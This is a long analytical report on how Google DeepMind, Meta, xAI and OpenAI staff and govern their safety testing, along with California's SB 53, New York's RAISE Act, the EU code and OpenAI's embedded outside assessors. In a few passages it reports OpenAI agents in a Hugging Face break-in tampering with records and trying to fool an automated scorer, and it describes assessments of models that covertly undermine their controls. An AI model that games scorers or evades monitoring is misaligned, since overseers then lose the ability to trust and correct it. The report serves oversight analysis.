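In August 2026, DeepMind's cofounder, Demis Hassabis, handed over leadership of the company to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who would report to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise the new leaders. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Kavukcuoglu presumably had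 a strong reason to speed up releases when he took over.

Later that month the Journal reported that Google would move the 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September. It is unclear how many of the 90 had joined DeepMind in the 2024 move, but Google had changed its mind about which part of the company such staff should work in.

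Some of the team feared losing independence and seeing less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Several therefore asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products" (quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech).

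The complaint about independence could be right even though the move takes the testers out of the organisation that builds the models. A manager in global affairs does not have to get Gemini out on time, but may have to persuade legislators that Google's models need little regulation. A finding that Gemini helps people make weapons would make that much harder, so the team could escape pressure over launch dates but come under pressure over what it writes down.

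Losing access seems the more serious risk, because testers in another division may hear about a new ability too late to write a test for it. Google could prevent this by guaranteeing its testers early access to models and training results, but its public statement did not include such a guarantee.

#### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known lapse in Google's publications came between those two moves, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed for the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google had agreed to be open about its models' risks and about any role outsiders, such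 as government institutes, played in testing them.

Google said that spring that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Yet ordinary users of the Gemini app could try the model within days, and the experimental label would not deter someone looking for help with a weapon. A short model card appeared about three weeks after the release, and a more detailed report took more than a month.

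In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, whose signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

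That answer didn't address the timing. Google had confirmed that it gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Testing at that stage can still improve safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. The first card also didn't mention outside testing.

The report was late even though Google had brought responsibility staff into DeepMind 11 months earlier, partly to make accountability clearer. The delay didn't follow the removal of a team, and nobody has shown that Google skipped its own tests. Sitting close to the developers may have helped the testers, but it didn't ensure that Google published the results on time.

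Google did better with its next major generation, publishing Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) with the model that November. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The UK institute had early access this time, and Google also obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators.

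Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. In July, the only full safety report that Google DeepMind appeared to list beside its framework was still the one for the older Gemini 3 Pro. The rule on later versions would allow this if Google judged the improvement too small to require a full assessment. Outsiders would have to trust that judgement, and some of the people best placed to question it were due to be in another division from September.

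### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team worked on problems such as bias and whether Meta trained its models on sufficiently diverse data, not on catastrophic risk. The Information reported that most of its members were moving to the group that builds generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the staff would keep supporting that work across the company.

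Lists of closed safety teams often put Meta's beside OpenAI's. Both companies presented the change as bringing specialists closer to the products, but closing Meta's team did not end any tests of whether models could help with biological weapons.

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new product features. For years, human reviewers had examined whether a change to Instagram or WhatsApp might affect privacy or harm children. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new or complicated ones. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation, saying that automation had replaced much of the manual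 work.

These reviews are different from capability evaluations, and NPR's report doesn't show that Meta automated its decisions on frontier models. A questionnaire would suit those decisions badly. A product manager can usually say whether a new feature collects users' locations, but the developers of a large model may not know what it can do until somebody tests it.

Meta reorganised the model builders themselves in June 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, became chief AI officer and took charge of the labs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs there but spared the small new group developing its most advanced models.

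Meta published its safety framework in February 2025, before this organisation existed. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, the company promises not to release it until it has reduced the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company promises to stop development. Both promises are firm, but the condition for the second is hard to meet. A model that made an attack far easier would not meet it if the attackers could have carried out the attack some other way.

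Under this framework, Meta's researchers and outside experts supply the evidence, and senior managers make the decision. The framework doesn't name a team to run the tests. Since Wang runs the laboratory, his managers presumably have a large part in applying these rules, which were written before they arrived. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone who doesn't report to Wang has to agree.

Meta's published results were sparse too. Its model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks but gives little more than Meta's conclusions. The lack of detail matters more for Llama than for a model behind a company's own website, because Meta let people download the weights and can't withdraw those copies if a tester later finds a dangerous ability.

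### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, makes the Grok models. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. CNN had reported a month earlier that several safety staff, including the head of product safety, had recently left. They left shortly before users began using Grok to create sexualised images of real people on a large scale.

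Two or three people can run public benchmarks on a new model, but they can hardly do the threat modelling, laboratory studies and attacks on safeguards that a full assessment also needs. If one of them leaves, the company may lose all its expertise in a field.

xAI's risk framework suits a small staff, because it relies heavily on benchmarks that anyone can run. The company published a draft in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for a final version and released one on 20 August. To meet its criteria for release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test in which prompts put pressure on a model to be dishonest.

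Numbers like these are easier to check than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But a model that lies in 49% of such cases would pass, which is a very low standard for a safety test. A good score on a fixed set of dangerous questions is also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The framework provides for an employee responsible for each of the main risks, but with so few safety staff, those employees would have had either several risks each or other jobs.

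xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised this publicly, which is unusual between competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card six weeks after the release, on the same day as its final framework. The card described the model's safeguards and reported that Grok 4 scored well above human experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.

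SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early February 2026. Musk reorganised xAI within days, saying it needed to move faster, and several senior people left, including cofounders. None of the four main groups he described was a safety group. The merger came too late to explain the size of the team in 2025 or the departures CNN had reported. It isn't clear that the merger changed who tests Grok for catastrophic risk.

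Former employees told The Verge that month that safety work at the company was effectively dead. One thought Musk wanted a less restrained model because he associated safety with censorship. They spoke anonymously and, having left, may have been unusually unhappy with the company. Still, their description is consistent with the Post's figure for the team and with the late card.

Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI. He dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders, and pointed to the safety records of Tesla and SpaceX. He may be right that some companies keep such departments for show. But SpaceX needs a government licence to launch a rocket, so its engineers have to satisfy someone outside the company, whereas xAI needed no licence to release Grok 4.

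### Companies with no team to close

Suppose one company cuts its catastrophic-risk staff from 30 to ten, while another has never had more than three. The cut will make the news, because former staff can describe the work it ended and the company's earlier promises are on record in old announcements. The second company probably tests its models less, but it has no cut to announce and few former staff to interview.

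A company that closes a testing team it promised may face two complaints, that it broke its word and that its testing is now inadequate. A company that never promised a team avoids the first complaint but has no better answer to the second. If critics concentrate on closures, they give executives a reason not to create a team, or at least not to publish its duties.

The Seoul commitments provide a fairer standard, since all five companies signed them. Each agreed to publish a framework, assign responsibility for carrying it out and provide enough resources. At xAI, two or three people seem to have been too few. Meta is harder to judge because it has disclosed so little about who does the testing. Google has far more staff, but it is unclear whether they will still have enough access to the models.

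Given the virology score on Grok 4's model card, xAI can't argue that the model is less capable than competitors' models and so needs fewer testers. Some smaller developers can reasonably make that argument about their own models.

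## Laws, ratings and outside assessors

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. California and the European Union have since created legal duties that partly overlap with them, and New York's take effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to keep a separate testing team or to tell the public whom its testers report to.

### What the laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, reviews test results before a release or extensive internal use, and uses outside assessors. It must also describe the "internal governance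 practices" that ensure this happens.

The company has to describe its approach to governance but can choose almost any approach. A framework in which the chief executive decides alone, on evidence from two testers, could meet this requirement.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to identify who inside the company ran the tests. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required developers, from 2030, to have an outside auditor check each year whether they followed their own safety protocols. An auditor could have asked who was running the tests, but the legislature left the audits out of the final law.

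California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. An official who got nearly the same summary three times in a row might suspect that nobody was updating the assessment. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't compare them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's law. New York's act gives companies less time to report incidents than California's does and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

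The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Companies can show they comply by following the EU's code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code comes closest to dealing with a weakened team. Signatories must define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives the board independent assurance that it is adequate. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A framework template by METR (2025), which builds on the code, has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate evaluation resources and a healthy risk culture. A company could satisfy the code with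 a separate or embedded team, but would find it harder with two or three people.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
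| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as a large developer. A company might worry more about being sued than about the fine, since a court case could reveal internal documents.

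In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override them. The order can't override state laws on its own. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets companies meet its incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard if the state approves one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

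### Did OpenAI have to report the Preparedness change?

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The Financial Times's account roughly implies that OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's duties on 31 July 2026. If that date is right and the change was a material modification, OpenAI had until 30 August to publish the new version and its reasons.

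OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under the California law. The section on responsibility is less than a page long. OpenAI assigns compliance in the United States to one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the EU code to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. For release decisions, the company relies on the Preparedness Framework, which gives the main roles to the Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

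Splitting the Preparedness team contradicts none of this. The governance document mentions the Head of Preparedness only in a list of those who may propose changes to it, and six other people or groups on the list could still propose them. OpenAI could have made a good case that it had not modified its framework, let alone materially.

SB 53's 30-day rule seems to be about changes to the published framework, and a court would probably hesitate to fine a company for changing something it had never been required to publish. A regulator could still argue that the framework includes internal protocols, because the law defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols". If OpenAI had internal protocols that made a named team responsible for biological and cyber testing, then on that argument moving the responsibility would be an organisational change to the framework.

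OpenAI also promised in the governance document to keep it up to date with its policies and procedures. If the company has abolished the post of Head of Preparedness, the list is out of date, though a small edit would correct it. On 2 September, ConductAtlas (2026) detected a change to the page announcing the framework, but it affected only the featured articles.

The answer would have been different under the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework, which named the team and listed its duties. Splitting the team would have made the published text false, and OpenAI would have found it hard to call the correction immaterial. The company removed the name in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Whatever its reason, the removal means it can now reorganise its testers without having to explain the change to the public.

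The EU code is more likely to have required an update. Signatories must describe in their framework how they allocate responsibility for risk. When they change the framework, they must record how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days. OpenAI calls its governance document a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU. If the full version names the Preparedness team or its head, the company should have amended it. The AI Office could then ask whether the new subject leaders had enough staff and authority. Only the AI Office and OpenAI would know about such an update, so the lack of a public record does not show that the company failed to report the change.

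A company also violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about how it follows that framework. If the split had left nobody to do the assessments OpenAI describes, that would be a much more serious breach than a missed notice. The careful cyber testing of Astra suggests that OpenAI still had people to do them, at least in cybersecurity.

### Models and incidents that fall outside the law

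California's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, applies to the total used in the original training run and any later training by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model isn't a frontier model. If the company later uses 2 × 10^25 more for an upgrade, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the upgraded version is a frontier model.

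California's lawmakers chose 10^26 operations as a rough way to identify the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than that. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but on this evidence it could legally have released several leading models without telling Californians anything about its tests for catastrophic risk.

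The company itself probably remains subject to the law, because training a single model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan said "most" models, not all. The EU's presumption starts at a tenth of California's threshold, so it should cover many models that California's law doesn't. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. A test based on what a model can do would fit the purpose better, but companies can plan a model's computing power before training it and can't be sure of its abilities until afterwards.

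The Preparedness Framework has no such threshold, and OpenAI says it goes beyond current legal requirements in places. SB 53 makes a company answerable for the framework it publishes under the law. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, but the governance document does not include that rule. It makes approval for continued development depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So even if OpenAI broke the halt rule with Astra, it may not have broken California law.

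The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

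A regulator could argue that the break-in qualifies, because OpenAI had designed its tests to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff, and many agents showed an interest in tampering with their records. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, as the outside investigators found. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after discovering its models' involvement on 20 July. Outsiders can't find out from the state whether it did, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information from the reports once a year, starting in January 2027.

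OpenAI has disclosed some problems that may not meet the legal definition. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months and set out how it would choose and investigate future cases. The reports are useful partly because they include smaller problems, which could show, before anyone is hurt, that an evaluation team is missing things. But the company decides what to include, so a fall in the number of reports could mean either that its models are safer or that fewer people are looking for problems.

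### Complaints and official responses

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the allegation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that had reached the High level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against a model at that level acting harmfully during large-scale internal use, and the group said the company had not put these in place.

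OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when strong hacking skills came with an ability to act independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The explanation may be sincere, but it is hard to hold a company to rules that it writes itself and, where they are ambiguous, interprets in its own favour. Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach, and that office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

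Members of Congress have even less power when they only write letters. The five senators who asked OpenAI about its computing promise in 2024 got a reply with no figures for safety research. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about its confidentiality agreements, and in May 2025 he introduced a bill to give AI whistleblowers federal protection. Such letters can put a company's position on the record, which helps when the position later changes. They can't force a company to produce an organisation chart, but a subpoena might, such as the one from Alabama over the Hugging Face break-in.

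The attorneys general of Delaware and California had much more leverage over OpenAI in 2025, because the company needed them not to object to its restructuring. Under the terms they announced that October, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit foundation. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can even halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on the board.

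These terms give the SSC considerably more power than the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does. At least one body outside management can now stop a launch, but the terms don't give it its own testers. If a weaker internal team never finds a problem, the SSC has no reason to use its power. If the team finds one but its managers play it down, the SSC has to notice from the papers it receives.

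### Employees who report problems

Testers often know that their work is getting worse long before anyone else does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act, it may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate.

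Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't get the report about them. The quarterly sharing restores a little of what OpenAI's directors lost in 2025, when the company stopped promising to send them its risk documents automatically. The whistleblower chapter covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a tester at Anthropic doesn't lose protection because a dangerous Claude model was trained with less compute.

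SB 53's whistleblower protection is less helpful to someone who objects to a reorganisation. If a biologist thinks that splitting the Preparedness team was a mistake but can't identify a specific danger or a violation, that is a disagreement with management, which SB 53 does not protect. Reorganising can also change who is covered. An engineer who moves from a testing team to a product team and no longer has any responsibility for these risks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside assessors among the recipients of protected disclosures.

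A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard such cases can be to judge. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three published a letter to the company's leaders and said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

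Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality policy while raising a real concern. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That is a high standard, but it applies only if the law covers both what the employee disclosed and whom they told. Even if OpenAI acted properly, other researchers may have become more cautious about what they tell anyone, including the outside assessors who were about to arrive.

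### Assessors inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders miss a lot by testing a nearly finished model, as most did until recently. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

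After Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for security holes that attackers could use, but it also means readers may learn of a fault only when OpenAI can say it has fixed it.

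Apollo Research was already worried about how companies would carry out such promises. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove.

The first four assessments, which OpenAI announced in November, differ a lot in what they cover:

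| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
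| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; a broader assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo is using the claim-based method it had proposed. OpenAI claims that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will examine training records, flagged behaviour and intermediate versions of models, and run its own tests, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

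#### Access and disputes

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce staff will work on site with several models, at least one of which is available only inside OpenAI, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected evaluations, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety documentation. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

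If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the SSC. It can also approach the SSC directly. Reporting to the SSC could matter more than any published report, because the SSC will get the findings without redactions. Its directors, who can halt a release, will then have some evidence that didn't come from the managers they oversee.

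Conversations with employees are more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

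These limits especially hinder the detection of a weakened team. A tester who thinks colleagues have stopped following up odd results is unlikely to say so with a company representative involved. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that there are no established standards for embedded assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

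#### Publication

Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

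Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the type that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face, but the SSC will still see those results.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to describe the limits of an assessment, which Apollo considers essential to the pilot. This right was already useful in early December, when, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said the company was limiting the assessment to a single part of the training of a single model. If so, Apollo can hardly judge claims about all of OpenAI's internal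 use. Its reports may be inconclusive, but Apollo can tell readers why.

#### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves each staff member after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments either, but *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that takes no money may still avoid antagonising a company whose permission it needs for future assessments.

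Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work could still make models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check.

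Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but said that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both descriptions are probably accurate. Access to a few sensitive systems can reveal more than broad access to ordinary ones, but employees also hear about problems that nobody thought to show the outside assessors.

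The bigger limitation for judging the Preparedness change is that OpenAI's first assessments are about alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of them examines whether the company's biologists write good threat models or whether its tests would detect that a model helps beginners make a weapon. If the biology group lost half its staff, the assessors might never find out. METR and Transluce are better placed to notice a decline in alignment testing, because METR is looking for failures that OpenAI's tests missed and Transluce is reviewing the tests.

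### Government testers and wider reviews

Government institutes cover some of the fields that the embedded assessors leave out. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. Their staff can include people with security clearances, which matters for nuclear weapons because much of the relevant information is classified. OpenAI says in its governance document that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting.

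If an institute gets more dangerous help from a model than the company's own staff did, it is hard to tell whether the internal testers lacked time, skill or support from their managers. The institutes also depend on companies for early access to models, and the British institute didn't get it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither institute can order a company to delay a model's release.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of long independent tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI says these supplement its own Preparedness evaluations. If the internal team weakened, outside testing would make up for part of the loss, but it would be less useful as a check because there would be fewer good internal results to compare it with.

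A review of a whole company is better suited to finding organisational problems than a test of one model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly rather than at each model release, so a later edition could show that monitoring had become worse after a reorganisation. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose, so the public may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it, as with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

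### What a safety grade measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a C+ overall. One of the six graded areas, governance and accountability, covers factors such as a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy. The panel assesses risk governance separately, as part of grading each company's safety framework.

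The index shows when a company hasn't published documents it should have, but it is much less sensitive to changes inside a team. In mid-2025 the institute gave OpenAI credit for being the only company it had graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Fifteen months later OpenAI was in a public dispute with three dismissed safety researchers. A published policy lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what its employees describe, but a grader who has only the policy can't tell whether anyone feels safe using it.

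The graders also rely partly on what companies tell them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped test its models, and that outside assessors had received both early and near-final versions of o3. That answer would earn credit for outside testing, and there is no reason to think it was false, but a grader would not learn from it that METR had called its time with o3 short.

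## Separate or embedded: the arguments and the evidence from other industries

In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who also runs research, while Anthropic and Google moved some of their testers away from the people who build their models. No study seems to compare the two arrangements at AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from banks, NASA and Boeing, which have decades of experience and some public failures.

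### The case for each

A biologist working among the developers of Heron, the imaginary model that OpenAI's advisory group rated High in biology, could see its laboratory scores jump halfway through training. An engineer at the next desk might know that a new batch of virology papers had gone into the training data that week. The two could remove the batch and keep the finished model below the High threshold. A biologist in a separate team might first see Heron a week before launch, when nobody would agree to retrain it and the main remedy left would be to make it refuse dangerous requests.

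Embedded testers also know the model better, which helps them draw out its full capabilities. Advocates of embedding add that engineers who think of safety as another department's job may stop looking for problems themselves.

The case for separation is clearest when a result is ambiguous. Suppose Heron scores above the indicative threshold on one version of a test and below it on another. Finding out which is right will take three weeks, but the launch is in two. If the head of research decides the biologist's promotion, the biologist has an incentive to believe the lower score, and can do so without lying. Schuett (2023) similarly argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers' desire to deploy quickly may lead them to play down worrying results from their own tests without realising it.

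A separate team with one head can also take charge of dangers that fall between two fields, and the directors can question its head. If five groups each do part of the work, all five may truthfully say they did their part even when a danger was missed.

The case for embedding testers is stronger when they are missing dangers, because embedding helps give them the access they need. If they find dangers and the company releases the models anyway, the case for separation is stronger, because testers then need a manager who isn't responsible for the launch date. A company can provide both by seating testers with the development team and having a manager outside that team decide their pay. A bank can likewise seat a risk manager among its traders and have that person report to a chief risk officer.

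### How much a second check adds

A company can have both embedded testers and a separate team, but the separate team is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the embedded testers.

Suppose two teams test every model and each misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the two teams always make the same mistakes, both miss it 20% of the time, and the company has paid for two checks and got one. The general formula for the chance that both miss is

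q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here q is each team's chance of missing the fault, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The first term is the chance that both miss for independent teams. The second is the covariance, which measures how far the teams tend to fail together. It equals ρ times q(1 − q), the variance of a yes-or-no event with chance q. With q at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%.

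| Correlation between the teams' misses | Both teams miss the fault | Share of the first team's misses that the second team catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

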